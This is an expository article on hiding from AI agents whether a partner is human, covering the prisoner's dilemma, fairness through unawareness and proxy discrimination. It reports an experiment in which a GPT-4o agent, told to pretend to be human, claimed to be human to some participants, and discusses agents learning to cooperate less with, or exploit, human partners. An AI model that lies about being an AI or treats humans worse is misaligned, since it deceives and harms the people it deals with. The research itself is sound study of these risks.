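# Identity-blind training: hiding from AI agents whether a partner is human, and how they infer it anyway

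## Cooperation between agents, and why hide who the partner is

Identity-blind training is a proposed way of getting AI agents to cooperate as readily with humans as with other AIs. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as agreeing a price or a delivery slot with a clerk or another program. The designer withholds any label that gives the partner type (human or AI) and rewards the agent by a rule that ignores the difference. The agent then cannot make its cooperation depend on a label, but it may still be able to infer the partner type from the partner's behaviour, and this causes most of the difficulty with the proposal.

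### Learning among other agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation. At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation and a reward and chooses an action. Its interaction history, *x*, is everything it has observed so far, together with its past actions and rewards. The policy, π(*a* | *x*), gives the probability of each action *a* after the history *x*. Training changes the policy's parameters. They stay fixed once training stops, but the agent can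 still treat two partners differently if its histories with them differ.

In this set-up, the designer does not have to show the agent everything. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the environment determines what each observation contains, which may or may not include the other agents' actions. The designer can likewise include or omit a label for the partner's type.

### The prisoner's dilemma

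A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried it out in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. In the table below, the agent's payoff comes first and the partner's second.

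| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

In this table, a player who cooperates loses 2 and the other player gains 4, while a player who defects changes nothing. Game theorists call this the donation game, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes it as the benchmark for work on how cooperation evolves. The payoffs also meet the two usual conditions on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) gives in general form. First, they fall in order from lone defector (4) through mutual cooperation (2) and mutual defection (0) to lone cooperator (−2). Second, two rounds of mutual cooperation give a player 4 in total, which is more than the 2 from one round as lone defector and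 one as lone cooperator.

Suppose the players meet once. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 4 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −2 by cooperating. Defection is 2 points better either way, so it is the best response (the policy that earns the agent the most) against any partner. Two players who both see this will both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is best.

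Repeating the game changes the problem because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Two strategies are common in this literature. In unconditional cooperation, a player cooperates in every round, whatever the partner does. In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, the unconditional cooperator ends with −20 and its partner with 40. Tit-for-tat loses only 2, all in the first round. A partner also does worse over ten rounds by exploiting tit-for-tat than by cooperating with it. Constant defection earns 4 in the first round and zero after that, while steady cooperation earns 20 in total. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4 and −2 by turns, an average of 1 a round, compared with 2 a round for steady cooperation.

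A player who knows that round ten is the last can defect in it without retaliation, scoring 22 against tit-for-tat instead of 20. If both players reason this way, they will both defect in round ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry expresses some doubt about this argument because it needs strong assumptions about what each player believes about the other's rationality. People in long games of known length behave much like people in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds as a workable substitute for an endless game.

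The repeated game matters for identity-blind training mainly because the best response depends on the partner. Against an unconditional cooperator, the agent earns most by defecting every round (40 over ten rounds, compared with 20 for cooperating). Against tit-for-tat, it earns far more by cooperating, at least until near the end. An agent trained to earn reward therefore has a reason to find out what kind of partner it faces, even if nobody intended it to.

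### Why humans might get the worse deal

An agent trained to cooperate in a population made up entirely of AIs could learn the policy "cooperate with partners who cooperate". It could also learn "cooperate with AI partners who cooperate, and defect against humans". Both policies get the same reward in training because no humans appear, so reward alone cannot favour either. If humans do appear and cooperating with them yields less reward, the policy can get more reward by using a label in the observation that identifies the partner as human or AI.

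The result would be a cooperation gap, meaning that the agent would cooperate at different rates with AI and human partners. Suppose the agent cooperates in every round with AIs and in half the rounds with humans, and all its partners always cooperate. Under the payoff table, an AI partner earns 2 a round. A human partner gives up 2 every round and receives 4 in half of them, for an average of zero, which is no better than if both sides had always defected. The agent earns 3 a round with the human and only 2 with the AI. Ordinary reward-seeking would not correct this gap, because the agent gains from it.

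In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may treat AIs as their ingroup and humans as the outgroup, although the bias they found in a point-allocation task disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. There is firmer evidence for the weaker claim that simply telling a language model who its partner is can change how it plays.

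Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models play a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it evenly between the two players. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, so the giver lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8. This is the same dilemma as the donation game, with lower stakes. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other, it falsely gave the model's own name as the opponent's, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o when it was playing Sonnet 4.

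Average contributions moved by up to about 4 points out of 10. For three of the four models, a gap of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, before the opponent's behaviour could have caused it. The direction of the shift is harder to explain. Models told to prioritise collective welfare mostly gave less to their supposed copies, while models told to maximise their own payoff mostly gave more. Llama 4 followed no clear pattern. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating who the opponent was, the largest average shift fell to about 1.3 points. In a further study, four real copies of one model played together, and Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to nearly 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies.

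The study shows that a label for the opponent can greatly change how much AIs cooperate, in a direction that would be hard to predict from the label. These results don't establish that AIs prefer their own kind. Only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions in the two-player studies gave statistically significant differences, and newer models have replaced all four of those tested. No prompt described an opponent as human, so the study covers only stated identity among AIs.

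A later paper, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also tested agents with wrong labels and attributed the effect to the identity information visible in the prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) does include humans, but it studies conformity, or how far a model goes along with what a group has agreed on. The model did not discount a human consensus, but it favoured a consensus of AIs most strongly. This differs from hostility to humans, though a person competing with an AI for the model's trust might not notice the difference. The paper also observes that developers document at length how models should treat users but say far less about how they should treat other AIs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the favouritism comes from training or persists despite it.

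### Withholding the label

If labels can have this effect, the obvious remedy is to remove them. The proposal is to make both the agent's observations and its rewards identity-blind. An identity-blind observation is an input to the agent that contains no label stating the partner's type. An identity-blind reward depends on what happens and not on whether the partner is human or AI, so the agent receives a reward of 2 for mutual cooperation with either.

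Neither part is very effective without the other. An agent that received extra reward for cooperating with AIs would have a direct incentive to look for signs that its partner is one. The reward would also reveal the partner's type, because past rewards are part of the interaction history. If mutual cooperation earned a reward of 2 with a human and 3 with an AI, a single round of it would identify the partner as clearly as a label.

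A model can also be told to disregard identity after it has been trained. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) studied language models playing assigned characters and found that they accepted wrong answers far more often from peers who resembled them. One of the three countermeasures it proposes is an "Identity-Blind Instruction". Such an instruction acts on habits the model already has, whereas identity-blind training is meant to stop them from forming.

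The design is attractive because it guarantees equal treatment in one narrow case. A policy assigns probabilities to actions based on the history alone, so if a human and an AI have produced exactly the same history, with no label to distinguish them, the agent must treat them the same way, however it was trained and whatever it would have preferred to do. The guarantee no longer holds once the histories differ, and humans and AIs generally behave differently. In decisions about people, the same idea is called fairness through unawareness, and it has often failed to produce equal treatment.

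Researchers already hide partners' identities to teach agents to infer them, which is another reason to doubt that hiding identities will lead to equal treatment. Weis and colleagues gave their agents no identifiers for their partners, so that the agents would have to infer from the interaction history whom they were playing. The partners were other learning agents and simple fixed strategies, with no humans among them. A designer who withholds labels to get equal treatment gives the agent much the same task.

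### Information, inference and use

An agent that isn't told its partner's type can still base its behavior on that type, but only if the interaction history contains information about the type, the agent infers the type from that history, and the agent acts on the inference. An experiment that establishes one of these conditions may leave the others open.

The record of a game can contain information about who the partner is without the agent inferring it. The fixed strategies in the experiments of Weis and colleagues consist of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Suppose that human partners tended to retaliate three rounds after a defection and AI partners immediately. The complete record would distinguish the two quite well, but a strategy that uses only the previous round cannot connect a defection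 with retaliation three rounds later. A classifier that can tell humans from AIs in the transcripts therefore proves only that the information is there, not that an agent has inferred it.

An agent can also infer its partner's type, which we call type inference from here on, without using the result. An unconditional cooperator might estimate its partner's type perfectly and never act on it. In a less artificial case, if humans and AIs both played tit-for-tat, the best response to each would be the same, so knowing the type wouldn't help the agent.

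An agent can cooperate less with humans than with AIs without inferring which partners are human. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's previous move. Its human partners defect by mistake in one round out of ten and otherwise cooperate, while its AI partners always cooperate. The agent will defect in about one round in ten against humans and never against AIs, even though it applies the same rule to both. Whether this counts as unequal treatment is debatable, but withholding the human or AI label would not change it, since the rule doesn't use the label.

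## How a training design hides the partner's type

To hide the partner's type, a designer has to control what the agent observes, what it earns reward for and which partners it meets. Any one of these can reveal the type, even if the designer controls the other two. Below, *T* is the partner's type, either H (human) or A (AI).

### The observation

The label identifying a partner's type can be as small as one entry in the agent's input. In one variant of their experiment, Weis and colleagues gave the agent an identity flag at the start of each game if its partner was another learning agent, and the partner's actual strategy if the partner played a fixed one. To hide the partner's type, a designer would delete that entry.

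A language model is usually told its partner's type in a sentence of the prompt, and deleting that sentence may not be enough to hide the type. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) puts language models in a simulated economy where they complete tasks for credits. One prompt describes the other party as "another language model with different weights and context window". The same prompt says that each party pays 10 credits a round for the computing power it uses, so a reader could work out the partner's type even if the description were deleted. For a deployed agent that books delivery slots, email addresses, account names and message headers can also reveal the partner's type.

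An observation is identity-blind if the type makes no difference to it once the partner's behaviour is given:

P(*o* | *x*, *b*, *T* = H) = P(*o* | *x*, *b*, *T* = A)

Here *o* is the new observation, *x* is the interaction history so far and *b* is what the partner has just done. The agent can then get information about the partner's type only from *b*. In a bare prisoner's dilemma, *b* is a single move. In a negotiation by chat, it also includes the wording, the spelling mistakes and the time the partner took to reply.

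When partners communicate in text, it is hard to decide what counts as a label. A partner may write "I'm a person, by the way", which a strict designer would treat as a label and filter out. The designer would then have to decide whether to filter "my kids are yelling, back in a minute", which only implies that the partner is human. Methods for removing such cues exist, but they have drawbacks.

### The reward

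Let *s* be the situation and *a* the actions that both parties take. The reward is identity-blind if

*r*(*s*, *a*, *T*) = *r*(*s*, *a*)

for both values of *T*. This is a condition on single outcomes, and it allows the averages to differ. Suppose the delivery agent loses a point for every minute it waits for a reply. The rule ignores the partner's type, but the agent will still earn less with humans if they type more slowly. An agent that can choose its partners, or choose how much effort to spend on them, then has a reason to favour AIs.

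Some designs add the partner's welfare to the agent's reward:

*R* = *r*ᵢ + *w* *r*ⱼ

where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own payoff, *r*ⱼ is the partner's and *w* is the weight on the partner. This total is identity-blind only if *w* does not depend on *T*. Small differences in *w* can matter a lot. In the donation game, cooperating costs the agent 2 and gives the partner 4, so it changes *R* by −2 + 4*w*. With a weight of 0.6 for AIs and 0.4 for humans, cooperating in a single round gains the agent 0.4 with an AI and loses it 0.4 with a human. If half its partners are human and it has no label, the two cancel out and it is indifferent. Any hint about the partner's type is then worth acting on.

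A weight of 0.6 for everybody removes that incentive, since the agent gains 0.4 by cooperating with anyone. It still has some reason to study its partner in a repeated game. The partner's cooperation is worth 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 to the agent, which might therefore give up 0.4 now by defecting if that would teach the partner to cooperate later. (A training method called randomized uncertain social preferences draws such weights at random.)

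Equal weights also don't ensure equal influence if the payoffs are on different scales. If the designer scores an AI's payoff from 0 to 10 and takes a human's from a satisfaction rating of 1 to 5, the same *w* gives the human less than half the AI's influence.

The designer sets *w* in the reward, but the trained agent may value its partners quite differently. Perrault and Wilder separate an agent's self-regarding utility from its other-regarding utility, the value it places on others' success for its own sake. They note that a model which gives up credits to help another may only be expecting a favour in return. One of their tests changes the description of the partner in a way that should not affect what the model gets back for cooperating. If behaviour changes anyway, that is evidence that the model values one partner more than the other. If it doesn't, the model may care about both equally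 or about neither, and a designer who only wants equal treatment could accept either.

### Anonymity among partners

The requirement that *w* ignore the partner's type has a counterpart in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' votes or welfare into one decision. For voting, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls it the anonymity condition, which requires that reordering a list of votes not change the decision. Giving voters unequal weights violates this condition. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to agents' payoffs by requiring a welfare function φ to satisfy φ(*u*) = φ(*u*σ), where *u* is a list of payoffs and *u*σ is the same list reordered. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts the same condition as an axiom.

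Suppose the agent has one human partner and one AI partner, and weights both partners' payoffs at 0.6. An outcome that gives the human 4 and the AI −2 adds 1.2 to the agent's reward, and so does the reverse. With weights of 0.4 for the human and 0.6 for the AI, the first outcome adds 0.4 and the reverse adds 1.6.

The condition holds only among partners here, because the agent still gives its own payoff more weight than a partner's unless *w* is 1. At a weight of 0.6, gaining 4 while the partner loses 2 is worth 2.8 to the agent, and losing 2 while the partner gains 4 is worth 0.4.

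Anonymity alone does not ensure that losses are shared fairly. A plain sum of payoffs satisfies it, and that sum is the same whether losses are spread around or fall on one party every time. *Learning Fair Policies* therefore also requires equity, which favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off.

There is also a reasonable argument for unequal weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Someone who thinks that humans have more at stake than AI programs, or that programs have no welfare at all, would want a larger *w* for humans. An identity-blind reward can't include this difference, even though the proposal is meant to protect humans from worse treatment.

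### Partner sampling

A designer can satisfy both conditions trivially by training the agent only with AIs, and the agent would then learn nothing about humans. The design therefore has to mix in humans, or models of humans built from records of how people play, without marking which is which. At the start of each game the designer draws the partner's type at random, and nothing that the agent observes before its first move may depend on the draw:

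P(*T* | *x*₀) = P(*T*)

where *x*₀ is the history before the first move. It is easy to break this by accident. If humans play only during office hours, or always take the role of the buyer, then the clock or the role works as a label.

The proportion of human partners also matters. If one game in a hundred has a human partner, a habit that loses the agent 10 points in each of those games lowers its average reward by only 0.1, so training will correct it slowly, if at all.

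The designer needs humans in the training pool, but the variety they add also helps make it worthwhile for the agent to work out whom it is playing. Weis and colleagues relied on this effect. They argue that without diverse opponents, an agent has no incentive to develop a general ability to learn about its partner during a game.

Human partners also behave differently depending on what they know about the agent. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a chatbot or another person. When they could exchange messages every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI. Humans who know they are training an AI could therefore teach it that some partners are safe to exploit, so the designer also has to consider what to tell the humans.

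### What a missing label guarantees

The guarantee of equal treatment for identical histories also limits how far average behaviour can differ. In any given round, the agent's rate of cooperation (C) with partners of type *T* is

P(C | *T*) = Σₓ π(C | *x*) P(*x* | *T*)

The sum runs over all possible histories. The policy π(C | *x*) does not contain *T*, so the cooperation gap is

P(C | A) − P(C | H) = Σₓ π(C | *x*) [P(*x* | A) − P(*x* | H)]

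The agent can treat the two types differently only through histories that are more common with one type than with the other. On the first move, after unmarked sampling, every history is equally likely with both types, so the gap in treatment is zero. In later rounds, the gap can be at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of histories, which is the largest difference between the types in the probability of any event that the history records.

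The same route can make decisions about people unfair. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, studied a system that decided each week whether a patient at risk from opioids would get a short automated call, a longer recorded one or a live call with a counsellor. They note that ethnicity could influence such a system even if it were not an input, because some groups report less pain than they feel. In their simulations, they trained one policy with the sensitive attribute and an "Unaware" policy without it. Both were highly unfair, as measured by the share of decisions that would have changed if the person's attribute had been different. Both became more unfair as the attribute's effect on the other variables increased.

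### Four standards of equal treatment

So far, "equal treatment" has meant several different things. Two of the standards in the table below restate the conditions on the design. The other two concern the agent's behavior and correspond to definitions that *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives for predictions about people.

| Standard | Condition | How to check it |
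|---|---|---|
| Blind observation | No label for *T* in the agent's input | Inspect the inputs |
| Blind reward | *r*(*s*, *a*, *T*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) | Inspect the reward rule |
| Equal rates | P(C \| H) = P(C \| A) | Count cooperative moves with each type |
| Counterfactual equality | The agent would have acted the same had this partner been of the other type | Model what the partner would have done |

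Researchers call equal rates demographic parity, which compares group averages. Counterfactual equality concerns individuals, and it is the hardest to check because nobody can observe the same partner as both a human and an AI.

None of the four guarantees the others. An agent can have blind inputs and a blind reward and still cooperate with humans and AIs at different rates, which is consistent with the formula for the gap. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) concludes that neither standard in its title implies the other, even approximately.

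### Tit-for-tat and honest mistakes

Suppose the tit-for-tat agent's human partners again defect by mistake in 10% of rounds, but its AI partners now do so too, in 2% of rounds. From the second round onwards, the agent cooperates 90% of the time with humans and 98% of the time with AIs. On average, the agent and its partner each earn 1.8 points a round when the partner is human and 1.96 when it is an AI.

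The 8-point gap is the largest that any policy could produce from the partner's last move alone. Policies with longer memories can produce much larger gaps, also without a label. An agent that stops cooperating for good after a partner's first defection will still be cooperating in round 21 with 67% of its AI partners, but with only 12% of its human ones.

Tit-for-tat meets the standard of blind observation, and a designer can train it with a blind reward. It fails the standard of equal rates. Whether it meets counterfactual equality depends on what would have changed if the partner had been of the other type.

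One way to model this is to let a random number between 0 and 1 stand for the partner's luck in each round. A human defects by mistake if the number is below 0.10, and an AI does so if it is below 0.02. If a human has just defected, the number was below 0.10, and there is an 80% chance that it was above 0.02, in which case the same partner would have cooperated as an AI. A tit-for-tat agent will now defect, but it would have cooperated with 80% probability had the partner been an AI, so tit-for-tat fails the test. This calculation follows the definition for sequences of decisions in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which changes only the attribute (here, the partner's type) and keeps the agent's past actions and all outside influences the same.

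The 80% figure is based on the assumption that the same random draws determine when the human and AI versions of the partner make mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 98%. No record of play could show which assumption is correct.

Failing these two standards does not by itself make tit-for-tat discriminatory. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) discuss a well-known case of admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but mainly because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Anyone who considers department choice a fair reason for the difference is treating it as a "resolving variable", one that the protected attribute influences in an acceptable way. They use "proxy" for a feature, such as a person's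 name, that is correlated with the attribute and should not affect the decision.

Tit-for-tat is fair reciprocity if the partner's last move is a resolving variable, meaning one the agent can fairly act on even though the partner's type influences it. There is a good case that it is, because the agent loses 4 points whenever a partner of either type defects, and reciprocity sustains cooperation in a repeated game. The objection is that these humans defect by accident, more often because they are human, and the agent punishes them for it.

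I find the first argument convincing for deliberate defections but much less so for slips. Typing speed would be a bad reason to cooperate less with anyone. The rates of 90% and 98% can't show whether this kind of discrimination is present, because Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, no test based only on observed statistics can. Somebody has to decide which features of a partner's behaviour may affect how much an agent cooperates.

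A designer who is unsure could make the agent more forgiving. If it ignores half of all defections, its rates rise to 95% and 99%, and the gap falls to 4 percentage points. But a partner who always defects can then take 2 points from it in half of all rounds.

An agent told its partner's type could do better by this measure. It could forgive four out of five defections by humans and none by AIs, and so cooperate 98% of the time with both. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that considers only car colour overcharges that race. Adding race to the inputs of a simple linear model corrects the error, so hiding an attribute can remove the information needed to treat people equally.

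### Hiding the partner's type from people

Earlier experiments have hidden a partner's type from people or lied to them about it. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Of the 350 who played another person, 170 were told the truth and 180 were told that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played a bot, 188 were told the truth and 160 were told that it was a person. The bots used S++, a learning algorithm that adapts within a few rounds.

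Averaged over true and false labels, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bots did better mainly because they kept cooperation steady, while it declined between humans. People also cooperated less with a partner labelled a bot, whether or not it was one, and in the second and third rounds the difference was significant even after controlling for the partner's earlier moves. Disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The experimenters told 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

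The bots changed as well. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", the payoff it expects from its partner, and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that level falls. The level dropped as people defected against the bots, and dropped further when people knew they were playing a bot. It stayed much higher in simulated games between two bots. Since the level depends on the payoffs received, a bot can come to expect lower payoffs from humans than from other bots without being told which it is playing.

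Labelling a partner as an AI may not reduce cooperation in other settings. *Playing Against the Machine* found that people who could communicate with an AI cooperated with it no less than with a human. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and a bot played ten rounds of a public goods game, with the bot labelled as either human or AI. The group's behaviour, but not the label, predicted how much people cooperated.

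Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, withheld the labels that those experiments supplied. They assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent running GPT-4o, and revealed whether the partner was human or AI only at the end. People assigned to the AI waited in a simulated queue for a few seconds, as if for a human partner, and the researchers instructed the AI to pretend to be human and to write like someone texting.

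Hiding the partner's type didn't work very well. Among participants with an AI partner, 94.5% identified it correctly, compared with 57.4% of those with a human partner. The first figure is somewhat inflated because Ju and Aral counted people who chose the midpoint of the scale as believing they had an AI partner. Many people with human partners also suspected an AI. Still, the two figures average 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The sessions took place in October 2024, and a newer model might be harder to spot.

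Many cues could have revealed the AI, but the experiment cannot show which ones did. The AI inserted text in blocks, whereas people typed a little at a time. In the first tenth of the session, teams with an AI exchanged 3.9 messages a minute, compared with 1.6 in human pairs. People who recognised the AI sent it a larger share of messages about the task and fewer social ones, but this is only a correlation, and just 56 of those surveyed had failed to recognise it.

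In 97 of the 1,258 sessions with an AI, the participant asked about the partner's identity or named an AI system such as ChatGPT. In its first reply, the AI admitted to being an AI in 37 of these sessions, evaded the question in 32 and claimed to be human in 28. Of the participants who were told their partner was human, 96% still thought afterwards that it was an AI.

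## Why deleting a label does not delete the information

Researchers have argued about fairness through unawareness for more than a decade, mostly in the context of loans, jobs and advertising. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) repeats the usual definition, that an algorithm is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes such as race or sex. An agent with identity-blind observations meets this definition, with the partner's type as the protected attribute.

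*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) reports that machine-learning researchers have long thought that deleting an attribute from a model's inputs is not enough to make the model fair. The remaining inputs often contain the attribute in another form. Some researchers also expect the deletion to hurt every group, because a model with fewer inputs usually predicts less accurately.

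### Redundant encoding

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They had in mind companies that track people online, such as an advertising network that sorted visitors into 66 groups so that a bank could decide which credit cards to show them. A company could discriminate by replacing an explicit test for membership of a protected group with another test that gave nearly the same answers. They called this discrimination based on redundant encoding.

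Dwork and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation on Facebook. Deleting the profile fields for sex and for interest in men or women would almost certainly not hide that a user is gay, because this can be inferred from the user's friends. They cite an informal 2009 study, known as "Gaydar", which found a cut-off for predicting whether a man is interested in men from the orientations of his male friends. Information encoded this way can affect decisions without anyone knowing it is there, and Dwork and colleagues warn that the user, the network and the advertisers may all be unaware of it.

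After 100 rounds of negotiation by chat, an agent has seen 100 moves, along with the partner's wording and the timing of every reply. If the sentence saying that the partner is human is deleted, the agent may still be able to infer it from the rest of this history.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, which requires a decision-maker to treat similar individuals similarly:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

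Here *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for individual *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (total variation distance is one option). The distance *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how much *x* and *y* differ in ways that matter for the task. A missing label guarantees equal treatment only when two histories are identical. If one partner replies in ten seconds and another in twelve, a blind policy can cooperate with one and defect against the other. The standard of Dwork and colleagues would forbid this if two seconds made no difference to the task. But someone has to choose *d*, and that takes knowledge of the groups involved, which is why the paper's title includes the word "awareness".

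### How weak cues add up

Cues that each reveal little can still be useful in combination. Suppose that 60% of humans and 40% of AIs have some habit, such as starting messages in lower case. If half of an agent's partners are human and it guesses "human" whenever it sees the habit, it will be right 60% of the time. With five such habits, each independent of the others among partners of the same type, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. This rises to 85% with 25 habits and 98% with 101.

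Real cues overlap, so they add up more slowly than this. A partner who types in a hurry may both drop capitals and misspell words, so an agent that has noticed the missing capitals learns little more from the misspellings. A hundred messages from one partner don't provide a hundred independent cues, because a careful human typist is careful in most of them.

An agent can learn much more from other cues together than separately. A reply after ten seconds is unremarkable, and so is a reply of 200 words, but few people can write 200 words in ten seconds. Similarly, *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) notes that the language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of whether they are an immigrant if one also knows which country they live in.

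The type of model also affects what it can infer. Tschantz points out that a linear model cannot easily reconstruct a hidden attribute that equals the product of two inputs, because it can only add up weighted inputs. More powerful models can generally use more proxies, so a deletion that hides the information from a simple agent may not hide it from a more capable one.

A designer would have to know what the cues are to delete them along with the label. According to *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, removing every possible proxy is usually not viable, partly because designers cannot always anticipate the patterns a model will find.

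How much information survives deletion varies widely between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from all the other inputs in seven datasets popular with fairness researchers. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.68 for race in employment records to 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays. In a widely used income dataset, the AUC for gender was 0.93.

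### Four senses of proxy discrimination

A proxy, in the broad sense used from here on, is any observable feature or combination of features that carries information about a hidden attribute. Writers disagree about what else has to be true before a decision counts as proxy discrimination. Tschantz surveyed their definitions and found that they combine a small number of relationships, of which four are useful for thinking about agents:

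- **Capacity:** the feature can predict the attribute.
- **Use:** the feature affects the decision.
- **Impact:** outcomes differ between the groups.
- **Capacity-induced use:** the feature affects the decision because it can predict the attribute.

Suppose the delivery agent works by chat and its human partners make many more typing errors than its AI partners. Typing errors can then predict the partner's type, whatever the agent does with them. The other three relationships depend on the agent.

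| What the agent does | Use | Impact | Capacity-induced use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores typing errors | No | No | No |
| Cooperates less after errors, because partners who made them in training were mostly human and humans paid less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperates less after errors, because mistyped addresses cause wasted trips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cooperates less after errors but more with partners who reply slowly, who are also mostly human | Yes | None if the two effects cancel | Depends on the reason |

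Slow replies raise the same questions as typing errors. An agent that loses a point for every minute of waiting may cooperate less with slow partners to save time, and it would do so even if humans and AIs were equally slow. But if waiting carries no penalty and the agent has learned to defect against slow partners because they tend to be human and forgiving, it is using slowness to pick out humans, even though nobody gave it a label.

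Testing for capacity alone would flag too many variables as proxies, because almost any two interesting variables are somewhat correlated. In Tschantz's example, the result of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. Testing for impact alone would miss the agent in the last row of the table. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, brings cases over such proxies only when the overall outcome also differs.

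Capacity-induced use is closest to what people fear from a blind agent. Tschantz traces it to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who stress that it needs no bad intent. An ordinary learning algorithm will adopt a proxy if the proxy makes its predictions more accurate. An agent trained on reward will adopt one if it increases its reward, even when its designer deleted the label to prevent this.

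Distinguishing capacity-induced use from other use requires an experiment. Tschantz suggests training a model on data in which the feature no longer predicts the attribute. For the delivery agent, the designer could make typing errors equally common among humans and AIs. An agent that had been using errors to spot humans should then stop reacting to them, while one that had been using them to avoid wasted trips should keep reacting to them. The result may depend on how the designer equalises the errors, and there is no standard method for doing this.

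Another test is to train a second agent with the label restored. If this agent relies less on typing errors, the first agent was probably using them as a proxy for the label. This test can also mislead, because some algorithms spread weight over every useful input. Such an algorithm may give two equally good predictors a weight of 0.5 each, where either one alone would have received 1.

### Association and influence in one definition

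*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) combines capacity and use in a definition that a computer can check. A decision-making program has "proxy use" of an attribute if the result of some intermediate step in the program is strongly associated with the attribute and also causally influences the final decision.

They measure association by

1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

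where *X* is the result of the step, *Z* is the attribute and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The formula deliberately counts prediction in both directions. Given enough inputs, almost any attribute is predictable from all of them together, so a one-way measure would condemn nearly every model that learns from data.

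Influence is the probability that the decision would change if the step's result were swapped for the result from another individual, drawn at random.

Suppose half of the delivery agent's partners are human, 80% of humans and 5% of AIs mistype at least once, and the agent defects against every partner who mistypes. The step "has this partner mistyped?" has an association of 0.32 with the partner's type and an influence of 0.49 on the decision. If the agent applied the rule to only one partner in ten, chosen at random, the association would still be 0.32 but the influence would fall to 0.05. Users of the definition must decide how high both numbers have to be for a step to count.

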